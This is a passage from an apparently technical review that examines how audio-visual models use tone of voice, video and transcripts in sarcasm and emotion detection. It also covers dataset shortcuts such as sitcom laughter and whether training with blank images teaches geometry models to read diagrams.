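Adding the sound changed the model's behaviour a lot. It called 52% of the clips sarcastic from the transcript alone and 71% with the sound added. The average that Li and colleagues report, in the last row, fell by only 3.6 points, which makes the change look small. The ordinary F1 for sarcastic clips would have been even more misleading, because it rose by 5 points while staying below the score of the rule that uses no input.

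The sound seems to have lowered the model's threshold for calling a clip sarcastic without making it much better at telling sarcastic clips from sincere ones. From the transcript, it flagged 61.5% of the sarcastic clips and 44.3% of the sincere ones, a gap of 17 percentage points. With the sound, it flagged 79.7% and 63.9%, a gap of 16.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common sarcasm is. Gao and colleagues estimate that more than 95% of natural speech is sincere. If 50 of 1,000 remarks were sarcastic and these rates held, adding sound would help the model detect about nine more of them but also produce nearly 190 more false positives.

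The later steps fit the same pattern. When Li and colleagues added sound to the transcript and video, the new errors were mostly false positives, with 12 false positives and 6 missed cases on MCSD, and 8 and 2 on MUStARD++. When they added video to the transcript and sound, or the transcript to the sound and video, the new errors were mostly missed cases. So sound generally made this model more likely to label a remark sarcastic, and the other two inputs made it less likely. Schuller reports in *CHARM* that language models without task-specific training call too many remarks sarcastic at every level of ability. If so, an input that makes them more likely to do this would worsen an existing bias.

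### How much 181 clips can settle

For an accuracy of about 60% on 181 clips, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{181}} \approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points. The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so 60% means roughly 53–67%. On the 406 MCSD clips, the margin is about 5 points.

A comparison of two runs on the same clips is somewhat more precise, because clips with the same result in both runs cancel out. For the 24 corrected and 13 spoiled answers, the standard error of the difference is

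$$\frac{\sqrt{24 + 13 - (24-13)^2/181}}{181} \approx 0.033.$$

The gain from sound is therefore 6.1 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 12.6. If sound made no difference and each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would happen about one time in ten.

Li and colleagues tested each step that added one input and, after correcting for the number of tests, found no significant change in overall accuracy on either dataset. But adding sound on MCSD significantly reduced missed sarcasm and increased false positives (p < 0.001 for both). The evidence that sound changed the kind of error is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed the number.

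A two-point lead on MUStARD++ isn't a good reason to drop an input, because the ranking of inputs changed between two versions of Li and colleagues' paper. The ranking comes from a separate experiment in which they trained small classifiers on features that larger models had extracted from each input. In the 2025 version, sound with video did best (77.9), ahead of all three inputs (75.1). In the revision, all three did best (73.3), ahead of sound with video (71.2). The researchers had switched to newer models and a slightly different average, and each result came from a single training run.

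### What "sound" and "video" contain

Adding the soundtrack to a transcript gives the model the speaker's tone of voice and a second copy of the words. Either could improve the model's performance. The voice might make clear which word the speaker stressed, or the repetition might give the words more weight. Separating these two effects requires altered recordings.

Sound also did worse than the transcript on MCSD, even though it contains the same words and more. The transcripts had been corrected by hand, but with sound the model had to recognise the words itself. The comparison therefore partly measures how well Qwen2.5-Omni understands spoken Chinese.

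The sound does contain useful information about the label. Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MCSD, and it scored 74.9 with sound alone, 69.8 with text, 55.5 with video and 76.6 with all three. But some of the information in the sound may come from the audience, since stand-up comedy has laughter too, and a punchline is more likely to get a laugh than the sentence leading up to it.

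The weak video scores need similar caution. Gao and colleagues took eight frames from each clip, and the clips last 14 seconds on average, so nearly two seconds pass between frames and the model can easily miss an eye-roll or a brief smirk. They got a worse score, 45.3, with 16 frames, but they also used a different image model, so the result doesn't show that extra frames are useless. Li and colleagues likewise attribute their low video scores to representing video as sampled frames. We can learn little from these results about how much a moving face reveals to a human viewer.

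### What people and models get from each input

None of this shows how much information each input gives a person. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) collected separate human judgements for each input. The dataset has 214 statements from four satirical German television shows, 120 of them sarcastic. Three people labelled each statement from the video with sound. Other annotators judged the same statements from the transcript alone, the sound alone or the muted video, and nobody judged a statement in more than one form.

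The comparison uses the 155 statements on which all three labels agreed, 96 sarcastic and 59 sincere. The F1 scores are again averages over both classes. The counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash are calculated from its published precision, recall and F1, and reproduce those scores exactly.

| Input | People, F1 | Gemini, F1 | Sarcastic found (of 96) | Sincere flagged (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | 84.4 | 73 | 1 |
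| Sound | 87.9 | 66.8 | 45 | 0 |
| Muted video | 68.6 | 59.1 | 58 | 24 |
| Transcript and sound | – | 92.1 | 84 | 0 |
| Transcript and video | – | 88.5 | 85 | 6 |
| Sound and video | Sets the labels | 79.6 | 80 | 14 |
| All three | – | 91.8 | 90 | 6 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on sound and that models fail to use it. The claim about people is doubtful, because they scored only 1.8 points higher from sound than from the transcript, a difference of about three statements, and the recording also gave them the words. The labels show that readers could usually judge whether these statements were sarcastic from the words alone. This may not hold for ordinary conversation, because the shows are scripted satire and the researchers picked statements that seemed either likely to be sarcastic or clearly sincere.

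The second half is true of Gemini when it had only the sound. It never labelled a sincere statement sarcastic, but it missed more than half of the sarcastic ones, so its main problem was excessive caution. The prompt told it to "use ONLY vocal cues", while the annotators could also use the words they heard. This difference makes the comparison unequal, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the researchers also tried a general prompt without that restriction and reported whichever worked better.

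Adding sound to the transcript helped Gemini, which found 11 more sarcastic statements and made one fewer false positive. Sound had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-Omni on Chinese comedy. Adding video as well left Gemini's number of correct answers at 143 of 155, because it found six more sarcastic statements but wrongly flagged six more sincere ones. A table of accuracies would not show this effect.

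Qwen2.5-Omni called most statements in the German set sarcastic. By the same calculation, it flagged 94 of the 96 sarcastic statements and 42 of the 59 sincere ones when given only the transcript. Adding sound reduced the false positives to 38, and adding video as well reduced them to 30. So the effect of sound can vary even within one model. Some of the change may come from the prompts and settings, because Scott and colleagues chose the best ones separately for each combination of inputs, using the same statements they scored.

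The models did far worse when Scott and colleagues added up to 15 seconds of the preceding conversation. On the full set of 214 statements, the best text model fell from 83.3 to 45.6, and Gemini with sound and video fell from 74.9 to 52.2, the same score as random guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were judging the wrong sentence, even though the prompt quoted the one to classify.

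### Taking out the laughter

Sitcoms signal sarcasm in ways that ordinary conversation doesn't. In *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) identify three shortcuts in MUStARD++.

The first is canned laughter, which often follows sarcastic lines and rarely follows sincere ones. The second is the character's name, because some characters are sarcastic far more often than others. The third is a pair of emotion labels that annotators gave each clip, one for the emotion the speaker expressed and one for the underlying emotion. The two labels differ in 99% of the sarcastic clips and 5.3% of the sincere ones, so a system that receives both can classify nearly all the clips correctly just by checking whether they differ.

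Wang and colleagues made a cleaner version, MUStARD++R, by deleting the character and emotion labels and trimming each clip to run from the start of the first word to the end of the last. The trimming removes the laughter that follows a line, but also any look the speaker gives after finishing it, so a lower score may not be due entirely to the missing laughter.

When the laughter was removed from the clips, the F1 of SpeechPrompt v2, a model that receives only sound, fell from 73.5 to 43.6, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 63.0%. The paper's results table prints the two accuracies in the precision column, but the text labels them correctly. The F1, accuracy and published recall are consistent with a test of about 120 clips in which the model found 36 of 62 sarcastic clips with the laughter and 17 of 61 without it, with no false positives in either case.

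Laughter therefore accounts for much of what the model had detected. But 17 correct flags out of 17 would be very unlikely by luck, so the trimmed clips must still contain a reliable cue. That cue could be the tone of voice or laughter that starts before the speaker has finished.

Most other systems changed much less. Five earlier systems that combine several inputs lost between 0.6 and 3.1 points. GPT-4o rose from 71.7 to 75.2 and Gemini 2.5 from 72.2 to 73.7, mainly because they made fewer false positives. Wang and colleagues suggest that the character names had misled these two models. They may be right, but gains of this size are within the margin of error for a few hundred clips.

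Their own system tries to keep only what each input adds to another. For a main input $x_p$, a supporting input $x_a$ and the answer $y$, it learns a compressed summary $b$ by minimising

$$I(x_p; b) - \lambda\, I(b; y \mid x_a).$$

The first term penalises the summary for copying everything in the main input. The second rewards it for information about the answer that the supporting input doesn't supply, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the cleaned data, this system scored 71.0 with text alone, 69.0 with sound alone and 70.0 with video alone. Pairs of inputs scored 72.0 to 73.8, and all three together scored 75.6, averaged over five runs.

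Combining inputs still improves a trained system's results after the laughter is removed. This is good evidence that the system depends on more than one input, though an additive system could show the same gains. The cleaning removed the characters' names but left their faces and voices in the clips, and a model can use them to learn who tends to be sarcastic.

### Chandler, Sheldon and the other characters

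*Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (2019), which introduced the original dataset, describes adding sincere clips of popular characters so that a model couldn't simply learn who was speaking. The balance is still uneven. *Scale Is All You Need* (Gurjar and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a version in which 118 of Chandler's 156 clips are sarcastic, so always answering "sarcastic" for him is right 76% of the time. *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022), which introduced MUStARD++, found that telling a model who was speaking helped slightly with every combination of inputs.

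Gurjar and Krishnaswamy trained small classifiers on fixed text, sound and face features. They trained and tested a separate classifier on each of six characters. For three of these characters, they also trained a classifier on everyone else and tested it on the character left out. The range in the last column covers two types of classifier, each with and without the face features.

| Character | Clips | Sarcastic | F1, trained on the same character | F1, trained on everyone else |
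|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler | 156 | 76% | 68 | 60–63 |
| Penny | 125 | 57% | 61 | – |
| Howard | 136 | 50% | 58 | – |
| Leonard | 110 | 53% | 47 | – |
| Sheldon | 126 | 48% | 44 | 51–63 |
| House | 137 | 55% | 44 | 50–58 |

They attribute the differences to delivery. Chandler and Penny make their sarcasm obvious, while Sheldon and House speak flatly, which gives a classifier less to detect. This is plausible, and it would mean that a score on sitcom clips depends heavily on which characters are in them.

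The last column makes the explanation less convincing. Gurjar and Krishnaswamy describe performance as lower when a character is left out of training, but in their own figures that is true only of Chandler. Classifiers trained without Sheldon's or House's clips did better on that character than classifiers trained only on his clips. A score of 44 is also worse than random guessing would get on such balanced data. About a hundred training clips may be too few to learn a flat delivery. With the best classifier for each, Sheldon and Chandler score the same when left out of training.

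In a test on all the characters together, adding face features to text and sound lowered the best classifier's F1 from 68 to 60. Yet the face features received the largest share of the classifier's weights for every character, between 45% and 55%. Gurjar and Krishnaswamy take this to mean that the classifier relied heavily on inconsistent visual cues. The large share may instead reflect how many face features there are. They make up 1,800 of the 3,336 numbers that describe each clip, or 54%, so they would get about that share of the weight if every number counted equally.

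## Spoken sarcasm: separating the words from the tone of voice

A recording carries both the words and the tone of voice, so adding or removing the whole recording can't show which one a model uses. To test them separately, researchers have to alter the recording so that it keeps one and loses most of the other.

### Filtering, flattening and resynthesis

A low-pass filter removes all sound above a chosen frequency. The pitch of a speaking voice is mostly below 300 Hz (300 vibrations per second), while much of the detail that distinguishes vowels and consonants is above that. Speech filtered at 300 Hz sounds like someone talking in the next room. A listener can follow the melody, rhythm and pauses but can hardly make out the words.

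Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025), in *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, tried low-pass filter cut-offs from 50 to 3,000 Hz on a model that had to find the answer to a question in a spoken passage. Performance fell steadily as the cut-off dropped from 1,800 to 400 Hz, because this range holds most of the information about the words. It hardly changed between 400 and 200 Hz, then fell sharply below 200 Hz as the filter began to remove the pitch. They settled on a cut-off of 300 Hz.

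The filter leaves some of the words recognisable. When Chi and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on speech filtered at 300 Hz, its word error rate was 57.5% on one test set and 44.5% on another, so it got roughly half the words. *Prosody-to-Text* (Porteš and Horák, 2026) used a cut-off of about 450 Hz. Without extra training, the speech recogniser Whisper had an error rate of 100% on this muffled speech, but a smaller version trained on it reached 37% and transcribed a tenth of the sentences perfectly. The filter therefore hides the words mainly from models that haven't learned to recognise muffled speech. That is probably good enough for testing an ordinary model, but a model trained on filtered speech may be learning from the words.

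Unfamiliar input also lowers scores, much as it does with grey canvases. On filtered passages, the question-answering model that Chi and colleagues trained on natural speech scored 10.6, compared with 6.0 for white noise. A model trained on filtered speech scored 18.3. A low score on filtered speech may therefore understate how much useful information the tone contains.

Flattening is roughly the opposite of filtering. It sets the pitch and loudness of an utterance to their average values, which leaves the words in a robotic voice. Some of the prosody also remains, because the rhythm and pauses don't change. Mandarin speech needs less flattening because its pitch movements distinguish words.

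Synthetic speech can check both methods. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) transcribed emotional recordings and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice. Any emotion left was in the words, so a recogniser that still did well had to be using them. A synthetic voice avoids the distortions of flattening, but it replaces the speaker, the timing and any background sound.

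### Adding tone without repeating the words

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, used the 300 Hz filter to study sarcasm detection. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen3-Omni-30B, without training them for the task, on English sitcom clips from MUStARD++ and Chinese stand-up clips from MCSD (called MSCD in their paper). They first used a program to suppress audience laughter and noise in the recordings. This generally lowered F1 when the models had only the sound, with fewer false positives but more missed sarcasm. That fits the earlier evidence that laughter gives sarcastic lines away.

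Each model received five kinds of input:

- the transcript
- the full speech
- the filtered speech
- the transcript with the full speech
- the transcript with the filtered speech

The last combination is the most informative, because it adds tone while repeating very little of the wording. An ordinary speech recogniser got 9% of the characters wrong in the full English speech and 91% in the filtered version. For Chinese, the error rate rose from 14% to 154%. (It can exceed 100% because the recogniser also adds characters that nobody said.)

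Adding the full speech to the transcript raised F1 by 1.0 to 6.8 points, depending on the model and language. The English result is weak. Chen and colleagues averaged the results from three parts of each dataset, which differ greatly in size. On the largest English part, which has 841 of the 1,202 clips, adding sound lowered F1 by 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 1.7 for Qwen3-Omni. The reported English gains came from the two small parts, which have about 180 clips each.

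The gains on the Chinese dataset are more convincing. On its largest part, the full speech added 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.8 for Qwen3-Omni. The filtered speech, which keeps the tone but has hardly any audible words, added 4.5 and 1.7 points, or about three quarters of the improvement for Qwen2.5-Omni and just under half for Qwen3-Omni.

But F1 can rise just because a model labels more clips as sarcastic. The scores appear to cover only the sarcastic class, and since half the clips are sarcastic, always answering "sarcastic" would score about 67. Qwen2.5-Omni scored below that on the largest part of both datasets, whatever input it received.

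For Qwen3-Omni on the English clips, adding the full speech increased false positives by 9.8% of all clips and reduced missed sarcasm by 7.5%, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. On the Chinese clips, false positives rose by 8.6% and misses fell by 9.7%, a net gain of about 1 point. The model therefore detected more sarcasm in both languages, but it hardly improved at telling sarcastic clips from sincere ones. The paper's abstract describes this as more false positives without better detection of sarcasm, which isn't quite right because the model missed less of it.

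Filtered speech had much the same effect. It increased Qwen3-Omni's false positives by an amount equal to 12.0% of the English clips and 7.6% of the Chinese ones, so the second copy of the words is unlikely to be the main cause. Qwen2.5-Omni also produced more false positives in Chinese, but its English errors hardly changed.

### High pitch and irregular pauses

To find out what the models were responding to, Chen and colleagues measured 66 properties of each recording, covering pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. They picked out sincere clips that a model judged correctly from the transcript alone but called sarcastic when either kind of sound was added. They compared these false positives with sincere clips that the model still judged correctly with the sound, and expressed each difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations.

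In Chinese, the false positives had a higher average pitch ($d = 0.38$) and more irregular pauses ($d = 0.36$) than the other sincere clips. In English, they had higher pitch peaks ($d = 0.27$) and more frequent pauses ($d = 0.22$). These differences are small, so many of the false positives must have sounded much like the clips the models got right.

The sound of real sarcasm differs between the two datasets. The sarcastic English clips had louder peaks ($d = 0.47$) and a lower average pitch ($d = -0.36$), so the models' errors on pitch ran opposite to the real difference. The sarcastic Chinese clips had more total pause time ($d = 0.80$), lasted longer ($d = 0.76$) and had more rises and falls in pitch ($d = 0.74$), but average pitch wasn't among their main markers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow a stereotype of expressive speech instead of the cues that mark sarcasm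 in each language.

The evidence for vocal markers of sarcasm is stronger in English than in Chinese. Total pause time and the number of pitch movements both increase with clip length, so the Chinese markers may partly reflect the fact that the sarcastic clips are longer. Both datasets also consist of performances for an audience, and people may sound different when they are sarcastic in everyday conversation.

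### Changing only the pitch and the pauses

Chen and colleagues tested whether pitch and pauses caused the false positives, since a shared pattern alone doesn't prove that they did. They took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly with both kinds of sound and edited them to have the features the false positives shared. They raised the pitch by 8.8%, about one and a half semitones, using a method that leaves the words unchanged. In English, they made pauses 1.49 times as long. In Chinese, they lengthened pauses so that the longest grew by 27% and pause lengths varied 42% more. They added no new pauses and kept the changes within the range of the natural false positives.

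The models had called all of these clips sincere, so the false-positive rate started at zero. After the changes, it rose to 19–41% in Chinese and 34–61% in English, depending on the model and the kind of sound. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate, 60.5%, when given the transcript and filtered speech for English clips.

The sample size is unclear. The paper reports 268 Chinese and 95 English clips alongside these results, but 391 and 137 in its quality check of the altered recordings. The percentages fit neither set of counts. For example, no whole number of clips out of 95 or 137 gives 60.53%.

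The researchers also ran the test in reverse, giving false positives a more ordinary pitch and ordinary pauses. Between 30% and 56% of the verdicts changed to the correct "not sarcastic". This is supporting evidence, but both tests began with clips selected for the model's verdict, so a change could only count in favour of the hypothesis. If some of those verdicts were borderline, almost any alteration would change a few of them. The processing also lowered the estimated sound quality slightly.

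The researchers didn't test an equally large but irrelevant change, such as lowering the pitch by 8.8% and shortening the pauses. It is hard to believe that this would turn 60% of correct answers into false positives, so pitch and pauses very likely matter. But without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect is due to them. The researchers also changed pitch and pauses together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

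Chen and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on recordings altered in the same way. Between 4.7% and 17.1% of its correct verdicts became false positives, well below the rates for the Qwen models. Its ordinary errors showed a similar pattern, with false positives rising by 13.2 percentage points when it received the English speech as well as the transcript. When the researchers based the changes on Gemini's own false positives, the rate for English speech alone rose from 8.9% to 29.9%. Both families of model may share the general weakness, but their stereotypes differ, since Gemini's false positives in Chinese were notable for loudness and lively pitch movement, which the original changes hadn't touched.

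### Four versions of every utterance

In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) separated words and tone more systematically. They made four versions each of 690 English utterances from MUStARD, half of them sarcastic, and of 3,960 utterances from CMMA, a collection of Chinese conversations in which 11.4% of utterances are sarcastic.

For the words-kept version, the researchers flattened pitch and loudness, though in Mandarin they only halved the pitch movements. For the tone-kept version, they used a program that separates a voice's pitch from the changing resonances that turn it into vowels and consonants. They replaced those resonances with a fixed one, which keeps the melody but makes the words very hard to understand. The neutralised version combines both changes and keeps little except the timing. As a check, they also had a synthetic voice read each transcript neutrally.

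In the main experiment, Qwen3-Omni-30B heard one version at a time, without a transcript, and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the speaker was sarcastic. The researchers also recorded how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no", which gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Version | Words | Delivery | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clear | Natural | 0.775 | 0.734 |
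| Words kept | Mostly clear | Flattened | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Tone kept | Very hard to understand | Natural pitch | 0.370 | 0.549 |
| Neutralised | Very hard to understand | Flattened | 0.343 | 0.471 |
| Synthetic voice | Clear | Neutral | 0.687 | 0.695 |

Keeping the words preserved much more of the model's ability to recognise sarcasm than keeping the tone did. The English scores for the tone-kept and neutralised versions are odd, though. An AUROC of 0.370 means the model usually ranked a sincere clip above a sarcastic one, which a lack of information alone wouldn't explain.

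### Correcting for the length of the clips

The cause seems to be clip length. The sarcastic English clips last 5.77 seconds on average and the sincere ones 4.45 seconds, so ranking the clips by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.660. When the words were unintelligible to Qwen3-Omni, it tended to give longer clips lower scores (the correlation was −0.72), which pushed sarcastic clips down the ranking. This made tone look worse than chance as a cue to sarcasm and exaggerated the advantage of the words.

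To correct for this, Sun and colleagues sorted the clips into five groups by length. Within each group, they weighted the clips so that the sarcastic and sincere ones counted equally in total:

$$w = \frac{\text{size of the smaller class in the group}}{\text{size of the clip's own class in the group}}.$$

If a group has 40 sarcastic clips and 20 sincere ones, each sarcastic clip gets a weight of 20/40, or 0.5, and each sincere one a weight of 1, so both classes have a total weight of 20. Once every group is weighted this way, sarcasm is no longer more common among long clips than short ones, and a preference for short clips affects the AUROC much less. Small differences in length within a group can still matter.

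The correction more than halved the advantage of words over tone in English, from 0.299 to 0.135 (95% interval 0.094 to 0.210). In Mandarin, the advantage rose slightly, from 0.139 to 0.148 (95% interval 0.103 to 0.193). After the correction, the synthetic voice still led the tone-kept version by 0.173 in English and 0.157 in Mandarin. The advantage of the words therefore doesn't depend on one way of processing the recordings.

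### Sensitivity to tone and correct use of it

The same experiment shows why a model's response to tone doesn't prove that it understands tone. Sun and colleagues compared the tone-kept version of each clip with the neutralised version, which differ mainly in their delivery. Restoring the tone moved the model's score towards "sarcastic" for 82.5% of the English utterances and 74.8% of the Mandarin ones. Yet the model called every one of these clips sincere, in both versions and both languages, so the verdicts alone would suggest that tone had no effect.

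A model is sensitive to a cue if changing the cue changes its output. It uses the cue correctly if those changes help it separate right answers from wrong ones. If restoring the tone raised every clip's score by 2 points, the model would be sensitive to tone on every clip, but the clips would stay in the same order, so the tone would not help the model recognise sarcasm.

Qwen3-Omni came close to this. When the researchers ranked the clips by how much the tone had raised their scores, the AUROC was 0.524 in English and 0.566 in Mandarin. The tone therefore raised the scores of sincere remarks almost as much as those of sarcastic ones.

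The model may still make good use of tone in some cases. In English, its AUROC was 0.106 higher with the original recordings than with the flattened ones. Flattening made the words harder to recognise, which may explain some of the gap, but the model's AUROC was also 0.088 lower with the synthetic voice, which was clearer than the originals. Natural delivery may have helped when the model could also understand the words, although the sitcom recordings can also contain audience laughter, which a synthetic voice lacks. In Mandarin, the advantage of the original over the flattened recordings was only 0.046, and it shrank to 0.006 in comparisons of clips from the same conversation.

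Delivery can also change how often a model labels utterances sarcastic without making it better at telling which ones are. Qwen3-Omni labeled 14.4% of the Mandarin utterances sarcastic with flattened recordings and 30.8% with the synthetic voice, but its AUROC was nearly the same with both.

### Why a transcript turns tone into a verdict

Tone produced many false positives in Chen and colleagues' study but no verdicts of sarcasm at all in Sun and colleagues'. The main difference is the transcript, since Sun and colleagues gave the model only sound. When Chen and colleagues used filtered speech alone, their Qwen3-Omni also called very few clips sarcastic, and its F1 was 22.2 in English and 14.3 in Chinese. The false positives appeared when they added the transcript. So Qwen3-Omni rarely calls a clip sarcastic from tone alone, but it can wrongly do so when it has both tone and a transcript.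 The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni fits this pattern less well, because it called many Chinese clips sarcastic from filtered speech alone, with a precision close to chance.

Adding text seems to make the model more likely to answer "sarcastic" regardless of tone. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues also gave the model the preceding dialogue as text. The model no longer called every clip that kept its original tone sincere, but it also stopped calling every neutralised clip sincere.

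A transcript could have this effect in at least two ways. Chen and colleagues believe that the model compares the literal words with the voice and treats any mismatch as irony. In one of their English examples, a speaker sincerely exclaims "You had no relationship!!" Given the filtered recording, Qwen3-Omni describes a "playful exaggeration" that contradicts the words in its written reasoning, and answers that the speaker is sarcastic. The explanation is plausible, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

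The model could also produce this pattern of false positives without comparing the words with the tone of voice. Suppose it answers "yes" when its total score is above zero, and an expressive voice always adds 1 point. Without intelligible words, the voice might raise the total from −5 to −4, and the answer stays "no". With a transcript, it might raise the total from −0.5 to +0.5, and the answer becomes "yes". This is an additive model, like the one that got three of the four weather items right, because the voice adds the same amount in both cases.

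If the model does compare words and tone, its false positives are evidence that it combines its inputs. It detects a mismatch that exists only in the combination, a serious sentence in a playful voice, and wrongly labels it sarcastic. A model that labels every caption that doesn't match its picture sarcastic would be making the same mistake. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that compares its inputs in this way from one that never relates them, because both get the item wrong.

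The interaction term from Sun and colleagues doesn't establish whether a model combines the words with the tone of voice. Corrected for length, the term was +0.092 in English (interval 0.014 to 0.146) and −0.030 in Mandarin. Like a term based on accuracy, it can be positive without any real interaction, because it is calculated from AUROC instead of the scores themselves.

Filtered speech would allow a better test. Its words are almost inaudible, so researchers can pair the same recording with many different transcripts without an obvious clash, although the timing won't match perfectly. If a high-pitched recording raises the score by the same amount whatever the transcript, the model is adding up separate cues. If it raises the score much more with some sentences than others, the model is using the words to interpret the tone. Researchers could apply EMAP to the full table of scores to measure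 how much accuracy depends on this interaction. Using one model throughout would also fix a weakness in the comparison above, because Chen and colleagues used the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering and Sun and colleagues used one that answers immediately.

### The same problem in emotion recognition

Models also tend to follow the words when asked to name a speaker's emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called LISTEN, which includes neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. Qwen2.5-Omni named the emotion correctly for 34.0% of these recordings from the audio alone, but for only 19.8% when it also had the transcript. Guessing would get 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that did better with the transcript, rising from 34.9% to 41.7%.

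LISTEN tests conflicts between words and voice using sarcastic lines from MUStARD++. When the models received the sound, they often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", regardless of the actual emotion. The researchers take this as a sign that the models detect the conflict but can't interpret it. Audience laughter could also suggest ridicule, so the sound may have given the models a simpler cue.

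*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) measured the imbalance with synthetic clips, most of which combined words expressing one emotion with a voice expressing another. The researchers told four models to ignore the meaning of the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the models' answers and the emotion of the words was 0.65, compared with 0.08 for the emotion of the voice. Both associations were statistically significant, so the voice had a very small influence. But the voices weren't always convincing. In a listening test, people recognised the intended emotion 39–62% of the time, depending on the synthesiser.

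Adding sound can change many of a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) found that adding sound to the transcript changed 34–38% of GLM-4-Voice's answers on one set of acted clips. Its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 62.7% with one prompt and from 72.9% to 72.0% with another. On the same clips, sound raised GPT-audio's accuracy from 81.4% to 90.7% with the second prompt.

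Information about tone of voice often reaches the language model even when its answer doesn't reflect it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four audio models on distinctions such as question or statement, where the answer depends on the voice. The researchers could read the correct category from the models' late layers in eight of eleven combinations of model and task. In seven of those eight, the models' answers made less use of the sound than of a written note describing the tone. Altering the internal signal pushed the answers in the intended direction, but it mostly made the model favour one category overall instead of correcting its mistakes.

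Newer models still miss mild emotion in a voice. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on synthetic speech in a frustrated voice. When the words were neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips frustrated, while people classified 65.3% of a sample correctly. Seven of the eight models recognised 73–100% of clips of strongly acted anger, so tests based on actors may overstate how well models detect emotion. The voice had more effect when the words were also frustrated, just as it had more effect on sarcasm detection when models were given a transcript. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the frustrated voice raised the share of clips labelled frustrated by less than 1 percentage point with neutral words and by about 6 points with frustrated words.

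## Whether training with images teaches a model to use them

A model can get better at questions about pictures without learning anything from the pictures. So if a model overlooks pictures or tone of voice, training it on more examples that contain them may not teach it to use them. Finding out whether it did takes two ablations, one when testing the model and one when training it.

### Crossing the training image with the test image

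Removing the image at test time shows whether a trained model relies on it. To find out whether the model learned from images, researchers have to remove them during training and then test the model with real images.

Ye and colleagues crossed the two ablations using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer, without checking whether the model used the picture. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

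They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and tested it on 601 other questions from the same set. The accuracies for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Shown in training | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
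| Captions | 34.6% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| No image | 31.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Grey canvases | 30.0% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

Training the 3-billion-parameter model with real diagrams added 23.8 points, and training it with grey canvases added 12.5, or 52% as much. For the 7-billion-parameter version, grey canvases added 78% as much as real diagrams (95% interval 64% to 92%), based on one training run with each. Yet when the 3-billion-parameter models were tested without diagrams, none gained more than 5 points, including those trained without diagrams.

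Both results make sense if the training mostly improved skills other than reading diagrams. Solving a geometry problem also requires choosing a theorem, doing the algebra and stating the answer, and a model can practise some of this from the question text. The lengths and angles are often only in the diagram, so the improved skills are of little use without it. When it is given the real diagrams, the model can apply those skills to what it could already read.

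Part of the gain came from learning to state an answer. The program could find no answer in the untrained model's responses to 104 of the 601 questions. But on the other 497, grey-canvas training still produced 51% of the gain from real diagrams, so learning to state an answer doesn't explain the whole effect. Ye and colleagues also note that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong, so other families of model might gain less from blind training.

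The researchers then tested the smaller models on matched pairs of plots. When an arrow marked the point to read, training with real diagrams raised paired accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and training with grey canvases raised it by 13.8. When the question only named the point, so that the model had to find it, real diagrams raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, which was equivalent to no change under the researchers' test, and grey canvases lowered it by 2.8. Training with real diagrams did improve the larger model's score on named points, by 3.5 percentage points.

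### When training makes a model worse at finding things

Ye and colleagues also trained the smaller model for 400 steps instead of 100, always with real diagrams. The table gives the results of two runs.

| Training step | Geometry questions right | Named-point pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% and 42.8% | 47.7% and 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% and 49.6% | 45.0% and 44.7% |
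| 400 | 43.6% and 45.3% | 40.7% and 41.3% |

By the end of training, the model was much better at geometry questions than before but worse at finding a named point. Comparing only the geometry scores at steps 100 and 400 would not have revealed any harm. In the first run, the model's answers to 137 of the 601 questions switched between right and wrong, but the net change was three questions.

The losses mostly came after step 200, when the geometry scores were also falling. When the geometry scores peaked, the model's score for locating points was within one point of its starting level. Stopping training at that peak would have avoided most of the losses in these two runs, but the two scores may not always decline together.

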